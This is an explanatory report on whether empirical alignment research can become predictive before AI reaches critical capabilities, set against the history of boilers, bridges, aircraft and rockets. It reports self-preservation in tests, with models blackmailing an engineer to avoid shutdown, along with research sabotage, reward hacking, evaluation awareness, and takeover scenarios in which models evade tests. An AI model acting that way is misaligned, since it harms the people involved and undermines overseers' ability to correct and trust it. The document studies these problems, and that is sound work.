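# Can empirical alignment science mature before AI reaches critical capabilities?

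## What would it mean for alignment science to mature in time?

Empirical alignment science uses experiments on real models to study whether AI systems do what their developers intend and how to make them do so. Researchers train models, test them, observe them in use, and change the training when something goes wrong. They cannot yet predict, within known error, how a new design will behave outside the cases they have already tried. Some leading researchers in the field think that AI systems whose failures nobody could undo may be only a few years away. Whether the science can become predictive before then depends on how much time is left, how long each round of this work takes, and how much researchers learn from each round.

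### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numerical connections. An algorithm corrects the connections whenever the network predicts wrongly. Pretraining takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the result as a very large predictor whose workings are hard to interpret, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026).

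Post-training turns the predictor into something people can use. Developers show it examples of good answers to imitate, then apply reinforcement learning, rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct, and penalising the rest. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Nobody writes the model's behaviour down as rules, so a developer who wants to know how a model will act mostly has to run it and see what it does.

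### What alignment means

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) defines a model as misaligned when its behaviour is out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) describes the difficulty as one of measurement, because training needs a score that a computer can calculate, and that score is only a proxy for what the developer wants. For instance, a coding model may earn its reward when its program passes a set of tests, but a program can pass by exploiting a flaw in the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. More capable models can exploit subtler gaps in the same proxy, so a score that was good enough for this year's model may fail for next year's, even if the developer changes nothing else.

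For example, in 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put models from several developers into fictional scenarios in which the model was about to be shut down. Some of the models blackmailed an engineer to prevent the shutdown, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) describes two possible causes. Post-training might have been accidentally rewarding such behaviour, or the behaviour might have come from pretraining, with post-training failing to remove it. The researchers ran a scaled-down version of their alignment training on a smaller model. The rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly and soon levelled off, which pointed to pretraining as the main source. Nearly all of the alignment training had consisted of chat conversations, which was sufficient while people mostly chatted with the models but not once models acted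 as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks.

The researchers then compared remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, scoring each by the average rate of misbehaviour over three scenarios (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime). Training on examples in which the model refused to misbehave lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%, although the examples closely resembled the test. Rewriting the same answers to include deliberation about values lowered it to 3%. A third dataset, in which a human user faces the ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, achieved the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The third dataset also gave better reason to expect good behaviour elsewhere, because it looked so little like the test. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) has scored zero on the blackmail test.

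It is less clear how much weight that zero deserves. Anthropic declined to report full results from an expanded version of the suite in the Haiku 4.5 system card (the document that a developer publishes about a model's tests), in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, which is called evaluation awareness, and Anthropic did not trust that it would behave the same way in a real emergency. *Alignment is not solved* (2026), by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, partly addresses this problem. It reports that, for the later Opus 4.5, his colleagues removed a dataset that had caused much of the awareness, and the resulting model was both less aware and less misaligned. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports other kinds of failure in newer models from several companies,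 again in simulations.

### Experiments, research cycles and model generations

An iteration cycle is one round of building or testing something, seeing what fails and changing the design. People on all sides of the debate say that alignment research "iterates" quickly or slowly, but they often mean different cycles.

A single experiment takes hours to days. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose and test remedies for problems such as deception and sycophancy. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for at most 48 hours and produced roughly 150 scored methods, or about one for every hour and a half of agent time.

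A research cycle runs from a hypothesis about alignment, through an experiment, to a change in how developers train or test their models, and takes weeks to months. The blackmail case gives a rough example. Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025 and released Sonnet 4.5, which included the correction, a little over four months later, on 29 September. Leike reports that this kind of misbehaviour was essentially at zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

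A model generation is a new frontier model that differs enough from the last to test whether earlier findings carry over. Version numbers don't reliably show how much models differ. In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts held-out text or code before further training. Lower perplexity is better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score similarly despite being almost three years apart, while GPT-6.2 does far better than both. But changes made after pretraining can also produce a new generation. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to models that reason at length before answering. Such changes can also prevent earlier findings from carrying over, as when Anthropic's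 chat-based training failed once models began to act as agents.

Researchers can't confirm that a finding holds in a more capable model until that model exists, because they can't yet observe the subtler gaps it will find. They can get partial evidence by trying a remedy on a larger existing model. When Chen and colleagues did this, their best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the ones they had trained on. But the original models were small (about 2 to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network), and the larger ones were also well below the frontier. OpenAI emphasizes learning from each successive model, but concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

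Research cycles also have to fit within model development cycles. If a research cycle ends after the next model has finished training, its results come too late for that model unless the developer waits. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026, partly to improve the quality of its alignment.

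### Three tests of maturity

Alignment science has to keep a dangerous technology safe, so it should count as mature when it passes three tests: its findings hold for the next generation of AI systems, researchers know in advance what errors to expect, and they can predict failures in conditions they haven't studied.

**Findings hold on the next generation.** A remedy or measurement developed on one generation should work on the next without being rebuilt. Anthropic's remedy for blackmail has done so thus far, though the doubt about evaluation awareness still applies, and the chat-based training used before it did not. Two cases are too few to establish a track record. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which introduces a broad test of model behaviour under pressure, lists tracking successive releases as future work, which it says would show whether alignment improves over generations.

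**Researchers know in advance how large their errors may be.** An evaluator who reports a failure rate of 3% should also be able to say how far the rate in real use may differ from it, and later observation should confirm that estimate. Part of the error is statistical. If a model never misbehaves in 20 runs of a scenario, a standard 95% confidence interval still includes true rates of up to about 16%; after 1,000 clean runs, the upper limit falls to about 0.4%. More runs do not reduce the error from distribution shift, the difference between test conditions and real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" of this kind, in which test results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. Nobody can yet reliably estimate the size of this gap.

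**Researchers foresee failures in a new regime.** Before models acquire a new ability or people put them to a new kind of use, researchers should be able to predict which failure will appear and roughly how often. The blackmail case meets this standard only in part. Theorists had anticipated the general problem, describing agents that pick up unintended goals and deceive people to pursue them, but Anthropic's researchers had to work out afterwards why their training had not prevented it. Abilities themselves are hard to foresee, which makes it difficult to predict how a system will fail. On OpenAI's scale, which uses the logarithm of perplexity, GPT-4 stood at about 0.91 and could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning. Below 0.8, the company saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki says that researchers could not easily have predicted which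 level would bring which ability. He thinks further abilities will emerge between 0.68 and 0.70, but he cannot name them, and he adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

A field could do well on the next-generation test for years and still lack foresight, because its remedies would keep working as long as each new model resembled the last.

### What counts as critical

Capabilities are critical when they could let a misaligned AI system cause irreversible harm. This is broader than a "Critical" rating in a company's safety framework, which applies to a single domain such as cybersecurity. The worst case is a takeover, which Paul Christiano (2026) describes in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* as AI systems that pursue goals controlling what happens on Earth. A person trying to stop them would be as ineffective, he writes, as one person trying to stop the US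 military.

There is no agreement on whether critical capabilities arrive at a single point. In the simplest picture, they arrive when one AI system gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could overpower humanity if it tried. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), distinguishes several cases. A single agent might have the advantage, or several agents that can coordinate might have it together. Humanity might also lose control because many agents seek power separately, over a short period or a long one. These situations could arise at different times, and some might never arise. Carlsmith thinks people can aim to prevent the single-agent case by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist. He thinks the coordinated case is harder to prevent, because the defenders would probably depend on AI agents themselves. Whether a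 model is "critical" therefore depends partly on the defences against it.

OpenAI's 2025 statement treats the first artificial general intelligence as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, with no sudden jump. By November 2026, the company was also writing about thresholds. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of several "successive capability thresholds". The two statements are compatible because developers can agree on thresholds even if capabilities increase without a natural break.

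What "in time" means depends on how AI reaches critical capabilities. If there is a single threshold, that threshold is the deadline, though Carlsmith warns that people may not recognise the moment when it comes. If there are several, the deadline is the earliest dangerous one. If risk instead grows gradually with each model, there is no deadline, and somebody has to decide how much risk is too much.

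### Counting the cycles

However one draws the line, a first estimate of the opportunities for learning is a division:

N = T / t

T is the time left before critical capabilities, t is the length of one cycle, and N is the number of cycles that fit one after another. Christiano sees a high risk of a takeover within three years and some risk within six to twelve months, but stresses that any probability here is a subjective opinion. The table sets T to one year and to three years. The one-year generation is a round number chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

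| Kind of cycle | Assumed length (t) | N if T is 1 year | N if T is 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single experiment | 2 days | about 180 | about 550 |
| Research cycle | 4 months | 3 | 9 |
| Model generation | 1 year | 1 | 3 |

Two people can therefore agree on every date and still reach counts that differ by a factor of nearly 200, if one counts experiments and the other counts generations. Running experiments in parallel gives more results per round but doesn't increase the number of rounds.

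The count also leaves out how much researchers learn from each cycle. If they remove half of the remaining ways models go wrong in each generation, an eighth are left after three generations. If they remove nine tenths each time, one in a thousand is left for the same N. Progress can also be illusory. Christiano calls the present remedies "promising but partial", and according to the introduction to his lectures, models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A cycle like that would lower the measured failure rate without fixing the problem.

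N also does not reflect whether the last step resembles the earlier ones. The halving calculation assumes that the final system's failures come from the same set that researchers have been working to reduce. If critical capabilities bring failures that no weaker model could have shown, a large N does not help with those. This matters most at the first critical try, the first time a system with critical capabilities operates in conditions where failure would be irreversible.

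Supporters of iteration, including OpenAI and Leike, believe that capability will rise in steps small enough for the lessons of each model to make the next one safe. In Leike's version, people only need to build a model that does alignment research as well as they do and that they can trust to continue the work, so they never have to align a superintelligence directly.

Those who doubt that iteration can prepare us for the first critical try argue that researchers cannot learn enough from weaker models about a system that could overpower its overseers, especially if AI systems hide their motives from the people testing them. If alignment failed in such a system, nobody would be able to try again.

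## How long did other engineering disciplines take to become predictive?

Some older engineering fields took more than a century to become predictive, though the figure depends heavily on how one defines the term. Engineers built boilers, bridges, aircraft and rockets for years before they could predict how a new design would fail. In most older fields, they had many chances to try again, and they learned much of what they now know from explosions, collapses and crashes.

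### Steam boilers

James Watt's engines ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have made them more powerful and economical, but Watt opposed it because he expected boilers to explode. Soon after his patent expired in 1800, Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States built high-pressure engines. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who works on software safety, describes what followed in an essay for IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Engineers quickly worked out how steam acted in the cylinder but understood much less about the boiler, including how pressure built up in it and how corrosion weakened it. They fitted safety valves, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt when a boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising.

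Careless operation caused some boiler explosions. *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005) quotes the historian Richard Hills on a boiler that exploded at Greenwich on 8 September 1803. The boy trained to work the engine had gone off to catch eels, and a labourer had stopped it without releasing the safety valve. Designers had assumed that operators would be careful and capable, but many operators had little training, and they could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices. The US Commissioner of Patents later estimated that 233 steamboat explosions had killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

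Many engineers also held false theories about why boilers exploded. One was that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. Between 1831 and 1836, a team at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to test such theories, in part by blowing up boilers in a quarry. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that the team found that water did not decompose in the boiler, and that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. The team also found that injecting water into a boiler full of hot, dry steam lowered the pressure, although many engineers had thought that it made boilers burst.

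The findings spread slowly. Apart from serial publication in its own journal, the Institute printed only 500 copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it. A government report with a print run of 10,000 repeated the findings in 1849, thirteen years after the experiments ended. Marten, the chief engineer of a company that inspected and insured boilers, complained in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* that an English jury in 1866 had still blamed decomposed steam for an explosion in Leicester. He had collected records of 1,046 explosions since 1800, which had killed 4,076 people, and he could not assign a cause to 397 of the explosions.

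Trial and error was working better than these totals suggest, because steamboat traffic was growing rapidly. Langlois and colleagues divided the number of explosions on the western rivers of the US by the total distance passengers and crew travelled. The rate fell from about 0.08 explosions per million person-miles in 1825 to about 0.006 in 1851, before the country had any effective regulation. Their figures imply about four explosions in 1825 and six in 1860, although the total distance travelled was 55 times greater in 1860.

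Much of the improvement came from small practical changes. Most explosions happened at or near docks. The pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did, while the fire kept burning and the water level fell. Boatmen knew that low water was linked to explosions, but not why. In the years before 1852, many installed a separate pump that kept running at the dock.

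Congress had required inspections in 1838 but set no criteria for them. An 1852 law required inspectors to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, capped working pressure at 110 psi, and let inspectors license engineers. Langlois and colleagues extended the pre-law trend to estimate the explosion rate without the 1852 law. Their estimate for 1853 was 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles, while the actual rate was 0.0022. For 1860 the estimate was 0.0037, and the actual rate was again 0.0022. These estimates come from a draft paper with only 36 yearly figures, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the rate clearly fell after 1852.

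The law did not cover factory boilers or locomotives. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, first published in March 1881, gives an insurer's count of 170 explosions and 259 deaths in the US in 1880. More than 2,000 boilers exploded over the following decade, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *The True Harnessing of Steam*. About 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890, so on average at least one in 500 exploded each year. Users had meanwhile raised the typical pressure from 30 psi in 1850 to 80 psi.

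British and American engineers worked from much the same science, but Britain had begun to enforce high standards in the later nineteenth century. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States, according to Leveson's essay. One American explosion that March destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts published boiler laws in 1908. ASME formed a committee in 1911 and published a national Boiler Code in 1915 (ASME, *140 Years and Counting*). The first edition, dated 1914, had 114 pages of rules for building and inspecting boilers. Some manufacturers fought its limits on pressure, but most US states and Canadian provinces later wrote it into law. Inspectors still recorded 127 deaths from boilers and other pressure vessels in the ten years before 2002, according to ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports* (2002).

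### Long-span bridges

Unlike boilermakers, who learned to make a fairly stable design safely, bridge builders kept changing theirs. In a 1977 doctoral thesis, Paul Sibly studied four large metal bridges that had collapsed, and he and his supervisor, A. C. Walker, found a common pattern. Engineers succeed with a new type of bridge, grow confident, and make each one longer or lighter than the last. Eventually a force that never mattered in the smaller bridges determines whether the new one stands. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian at Duke University, describes the cases in American Scientist (2004).

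The railway bridge over the River Dee was built from cast-iron beams joined end to end and braced with wrought iron. At almost 100 feet, it was the longest bridge of this type. The government inspector disliked the design, but he virtually admitted that he had approved it because so many apparently successful bridges like it already existed. The bridge collapsed in 1847.

The Tay Bridge in Scotland fell in a storm in December 1879, along with a train carrying 75 passengers. Its engineer, Thomas Bouch, had assumed a maximum wind force barely a fifth of the force that may have hit the bridge that night.

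The Quebec Bridge was meant to have the world's longest cantilever span, at 1,800 feet. It collapsed during construction in 1907, killing 75 of the 86 workers on it. Engineers had miscalculated the weight of the span, according to Design Observer (2013). The chief consulting engineer never visited the site, and the design engineer visited but lacked the field experience to recognise the warning signs.

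The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940 in a wind of 42 miles per hour. Throughout the 1930s, designers had made suspension bridges narrower and shallower without considering how wind could move such light decks. Several of these bridges had already moved unexpectedly. Engineers added cables to them but could not agree where to put the cables because they did not understand the motion.

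John Roebling had understood the danger better in the nineteenth century. He reviewed failed suspension bridges before designing his own, and he added diagonal stays to check any motion that wind might start. Later designers thought the stays redundant and left them out. This fits Sibly and Walker's account, in which engineers forgot the basis and limits of a design method until somebody "simply extended the design method once too often."

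The pattern fits some cases better than others. None of the Tay Bridge's spans was longer than those engineers had built before, and the court of inquiry blamed its collapse on weak cross-bracing. Poor supervision probably contributed as much to the Quebec Bridge's collapse as its record span did.

Sibly and Walker also noticed that the collapses came about 30 years apart. Two steel box-girder bridges, in Wales and Australia, extended the series when they collapsed during construction in 1970. Sibly and Walker allowed that the interval might be coincidence, but suggested that each generation of engineers may fail to pass on what it knows to the next. Petroski took the interval seriously enough to predict, in 1993, that the next major failure would come around 2000 and would probably be a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to the towers. Engineers had intended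 the type for spans of up to 1,200 feet, but by the 1990s spans were approaching 3,000 feet, he writes in an article for the American Institute of Steel Construction, AISC (2006). The cables often vibrated in wind and rain. But no completed bridge of that type had collapsed when he checked in 2004.

Two new footbridges closed because they swayed under pedestrians. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris closed on its opening day in 1999, and the Millennium Bridge in London closed three days after it opened in June 2000. Walkers push slightly sideways with each step, and designers had not accounted for this force. When a bridge began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it move more. Before the Paris bridge opened, engineers had tested it with 150 people dancing to a beat chosen to expose such weaknesses, but the test did not reveal the problem. The London bridge reopened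 in 2002, after engineers fitted dampers.

Petroski counts the footbridges as the failure due in 2000. This is generous, since he had predicted that a different type of bridge would fail, and neither footbridge collapsed. The 30-year interval therefore has little support. Sibly and Walker's mechanism has better support, because the footbridges failed in just the way they describe.

After Tacoma Narrows, engineers began to test models of long suspension bridges in wind tunnels before building them. Petroski doubts that better theory will ever end bridge failures, because engineers will use it to build longer and lighter bridges. He had observed earlier, in *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures* (Petroski, 1995), that engineers apparently heeded the lessons of failure least during long periods of rapid technical change, such as the 1840s to the 1930s.

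### Aircraft structures

The Wright brothers made their first powered flights in December 1903. Half a century later, engineers could calculate whether a wing or fuselage would bear a given load, but they were much worse at predicting how many times it would do so. Metal that survives a load once can crack after thousands of repetitions, a problem called fatigue. Engineers had long known about it. In 1843, the Scottish engineer William Rankine presented a paper on the unexpected breakage of railway axles, according to another article in American Scientist.

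The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Its cabin was pressurised on every flight, which made the metal stretch and then relax. Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in January and April 1954, killing 56 people. One had made about 1,300 pressurised flights and the other about 900. Yet in de Havilland's tests, a section of the fuselage had been pressurised more than 16,000 times before it failed.

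The test had misled the company because engineers had earlier loaded the same section well beyond its working pressure to prove its strength. This stretched the metal around the windows and other openings, making it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the Comets that carried passengers. Government researchers at Farnborough found the fault by putting a complete Comet fuselage in a tank and repeatedly filling the fuselage with water under pressure. It burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including those it had made in service.

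Designers then turned to "fail-safe" structures, in which other parts take the load if one breaks. But in 1977 a Boeing 707 lost part of its tail near Lusaka because of fatigue in a structure its designers had considered fail-safe. The next year US regulators began to require damage tolerance in new airliners. Under this rule designers assume that cracks are already present, work out how fast they will grow, and schedule inspections to find them before they become dangerous. This works only if cracks grow slowly and an inspector who looks in the right place can see them.

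### Rockets

Rocket engineers knew the basic physics before they reached orbit. They still had to learn how thousands of parts would behave together under heat and vibration, and they could test only some of this on the ground. The US Vanguard programme attempted 11 satellite launches between 1957 and 1959, and only three reached orbit.

SpaceX, founded in 2002, lost its first three Falcon 1 rockets even though the field had half a century of experience. A fuel leak caused a fire soon after the first launch. On the second, the upper stage shut down too early. On the third, on 2 August 2008, a timing error caused the first stage to hit the upper stage after separation, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX Falcon 1*. The fourth rocket reached orbit on 28 September 2008 with a 364-pound dummy payload instead of a satellite, as Clark (2008) reported in *Sweet success at last for Falcon 1 rocket*.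 Each flight cost about $8 million, and developing the rocket cost around $100 million including the three failures, according to *SpaceX Successfully Launches Falcon 1 Rocket Into Orbit*.

SpaceX flew the Falcon 1 only once more, successfully, in 2009. Two successful flights showed that the rocket could work, but they were too few to show that it was reliable, since a standard 95% confidence interval still includes failure rates of up to about 84%.

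Established rocket makers could also fail by reusing an old design in conditions it couldn't handle. The first Ariane 5 exploded in 1996 because of software reused from the Ariane 4, as *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017) explains. The new rocket flew a faster trajectory, which made one number too large for the old program to handle.

### The four histories compared

| Field | First use | When designs could be trusted in advance | Years between | Designs or units tried | Failures |
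| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-pressure boilers | About 1800 | 1852 for US steamboats; 1915 for US boilers generally | About 50 to 115 | About 100,000 US boilers in service by 1890 | Over 2,000 US explosions in the 1880s alone |
| Long suspension bridges | Early 1800s | 1940s, for wind | Over 100 | No reliable count | Several early collapses, then Tacoma Narrows in 1940 |
| Aircraft structures | 1903 | 1978, for fatigue | 75 | No reliable count | Two Comets lost to fatigue in 1954, among many other accidents |
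| Falcon 1 rocket | 2006 | Never shown | 2 to first success | 5 flights | 3 flights |

The dates in the third column are judgements. Each marks when a law, code or test method let engineers catch a known kind of failure before it killed anyone. New kinds of failure could still surprise them after that. If alignment science also had to pass the hardest of the three tests of maturity set out earlier, foreseeing failures in a new regime, then bridge engineering was still immature in 2000 by the same standard. That was tolerable for bridges because most new ones resemble old ones and engineers can keep building them after a collapse.

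### Getting it right the first time

Some projects allow no repair after the first attempt. Engineers have sometimes succeeded at these, including with devices that they could not test whole.

The uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 was the first of its design to explode. Its makers at Los Alamos had very little enriched uranium to spare for a test, and they trusted the mechanism, a gun that fired one piece of uranium into another. They had test-fired the gun without enriched uranium and had measured how neutrons multiplied in smaller amounts of the metal. The bomb worked as they had predicted, and it killed tens of thousands of people. Los Alamos had not trusted its calculations for the plutonium bomb, in which explosives had to crush a sphere of metal evenly from every side, so it had tested one in the New Mexico desert three weeks before Hiroshima.

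Nine years later American weapon designers badly underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. They exploded the bomb, called Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, expecting about 6 megatons, and got 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had counted on only the lighter one to produce the tritium that feeds the explosion. Very fast neutrons made the heavier form produce tritium as well. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The designers had extensive theory and had exploded a hydrogen device before, but with a different fuel.

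Space probes are another example, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use them to argue that aligning a superintelligence would be a first try of this sort. NASA lost two Mars missions in 1999. It lost Mars Climate Orbiter because programmers had coded trajectory models in imperial instead of metric units. Mars Polar Lander probably shut down its engines about 40 metres above the ground. *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* reports that engineers already knew its touchdown sensors gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, but nobody had written this into the software requirements. In 2012, however, NASA succeeded on its first attempt at lowering a rover, Curiosity, onto Mars on cables from a hovering platform. It had tested the parts but could not rehearse the whole landing on Earth.

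In the successful cases, engineers had a theory that covered everything that mattered to the result, and had tested the parts in conditions close enough to the real ones. Each failure came from one omission. Engineers find it hard to tell beforehand which case they are in, and the designers of Castle Bravo also thought they knew how their fuel would behave. Alignment researchers can test many parts of a model's behaviour, but they have no theory comparable to neutron physics for predicting how a more capable model will act in situations they cannot rehearse.

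### Should we count years or trials?

The histories do not support concluding from the table that alignment science needs something like 75 or 100 years, which would leave it no chance of maturing before AI reaches critical capabilities.

These cases are not typical, because historians write more about technologies that killed people in spectacular ways than about fields that became safe quietly. Failure counts also depend on who was counting. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* notes that New York State has an unusual number of bridge failures in one American database, probably because it reported them more diligently. A list of disciplines that became predictive also has a bias in the other direction, since it leaves out any that never did.

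Much of the delay also came from slow publication, conflicts of interest and weak enforcement rather than the difficulty of the problem. The Franklin Institute needed about five years for its experiments, and the findings took another thirteen to reach a wide readership. Inspectors appointed under the 1838 law collected $5 per inspection from the boilers' owners. The gap between British and American deaths in 1905 came from differences in enforcement. SpaceX had none of these problems, and it diagnosed its third failure, corrected it and flew again in 57 days. AI developers can also share a result within days, and they have commercial reasons to fix any fault that annoys customers, though weaker reasons to fix faults that customers never see.

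Other differences make alignment harder. According to the history that Langlois and colleagues rely on, the western steamboat engine had essentially reached its final form by the end of the 1830s. A lesson from one boiler therefore applied to hundreds of others for decades. Typical boiler pressure took 40 years to rise from 30 to 80 psi. Frontier AI models change much more than that within a few years, and sometimes within months.

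The number of trials is therefore a fairer measure than years, but only if we count just the trials that engineers learned from. To learn from a failure, they have to find out why the design failed, and the next design has to be similar enough for the answer to apply. Engineers learned little from hundreds of boiler explosions while they were blaming hydrogen, but they learned a great deal within months by testing a single Comet fuselage in a water tank.

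It also matters whether engineers are testing a part or a whole design. De Havilland pressurised one unrepresentative piece of metal 16,000 times and reached the wrong conclusion. A single AI experiment is closer to a test on a piece of metal. The closer equivalent of a new type of bridge is a new model generation, so a developer who runs several hundred experiments in a year has not tested several hundred designs.

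### What if alignment is only as hard as the steam engine?

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, does not expect developers to fail at the easiest version of the problem, in which they only have to train away misbehaviour that they can easily detect. He says alignment would then be about as hard as developing the steam engine, a comparison from a scale of possible difficulty drawn by Chris Olah, also of Anthropic.

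Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, argues that developers could fail even then. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. It had no brakes, which pumps had never needed, and he allegedly drove it into a wall. Dickens asks the reader to imagine having to build that vehicle in 1765, knowing everything about pumps but nothing about brakes, and dying if it goes wrong. The steam engine was an easy problem for people who could crash and try again, but it would have been much harder otherwise.

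Dickens applies this to an AI developer that aligns a model nearly powerful enough to take over, then builds a more powerful one. The old methods fail on the new model. A little tinkering would fix them, but the new model is clever enough to pass the tests that caught its predecessor, so nobody discovers the failure in time. Dickens adds that a developer might skip easy alignment work because a competitor is close behind. He puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 10% even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence, though he calls this an off-the-cuff estimate.

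I think the argument is right about what follows from having no second try, but it does not establish that the last step would bring a new kind of failure. The best reply comes from an alignment researcher answering a similar argument by Yudkowsky. He says, in effect, that developers will not go straight from a pump to a vehicle, but will deploy many generations of models and give each a little more responsibility than the last. The final model could surprise them only if every earlier one had hidden its faults perfectly while still being imperfect at everything else. He expects to see progressively larger failures along the way. Cugnot's vehicle gives his view some support, since it moved at about walking pace, and a missing brake could be discovered with little harm at that speed.

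The engineering record suggests that he is mostly right about the warnings. Suspension bridges moved strangely for years before Tacoma Narrows, and the Paris footbridge swayed the year before the London one. But people also have to act on warnings, and their record of doing so is mixed. Engineers fitted dampers to cable-stayed bridges when the cables began to vibrate, which may be why Petroski's prediction did not come true. But steamboats exploded for 36 years before Congress passed a law that worked. The same researcher concedes that people might explain away the failures they see, and so fail despite having many chances to get it right.

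## How many model generations are left before critical capabilities?

If critical capabilities arrive within three years and AI developers keep releasing flagship models at their recent pace, they will build one to three new generations first. If critical capabilities arrive in the late 2040s, developers could build eighteen or more. The range is wide because forecasters disagree about the date and researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a new generation.

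### Releases and version numbers

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the gap between its flagship models fell from 29 months to 13. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the company also made at least six other frontier releases, including GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, or about one every two months.

OpenAI has roughly kept to this pace since. It scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards in internal tests, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, seven weeks after Opus 5.5, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of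 September.

The small step in version number from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra is a misleading guide to how much the model changed. OpenAI reported that the newer model scored 5.2 points higher on a test of multi-step professional work and 22 points higher on an internal test of cyber ability. But Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, judged it more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and he kept using Opus 5.5 for most of his work.

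### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many standard tests into one score to compare models that were not all run on the same tests. GPT-4 scores about 126 on this index, GPT-5 about 150 and GPT-6 Astra about 167. OpenAI's models gained 24 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or about 10 a year, and 17 points in the next 13 months, or about 16 a year. If the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 counts as one generation, a developer gaining 16 points a year needs about 18 months for each generation.

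The best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Around that time, developers introduced reasoning models and began to rely more on reinforcement learning. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch fitted several kinds of curve to past results on four measures of capability, then tested how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

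It is less clear whether progress has sped up again since. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of notes, that each leading company has sped up once. On this account, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, which let Anthropic catch up and take the lead. The frontier is therefore moving about twice as fast as it used to, not four times. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 and attributes most of the change to AI-assisted research. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic instead benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year after OpenAI did.

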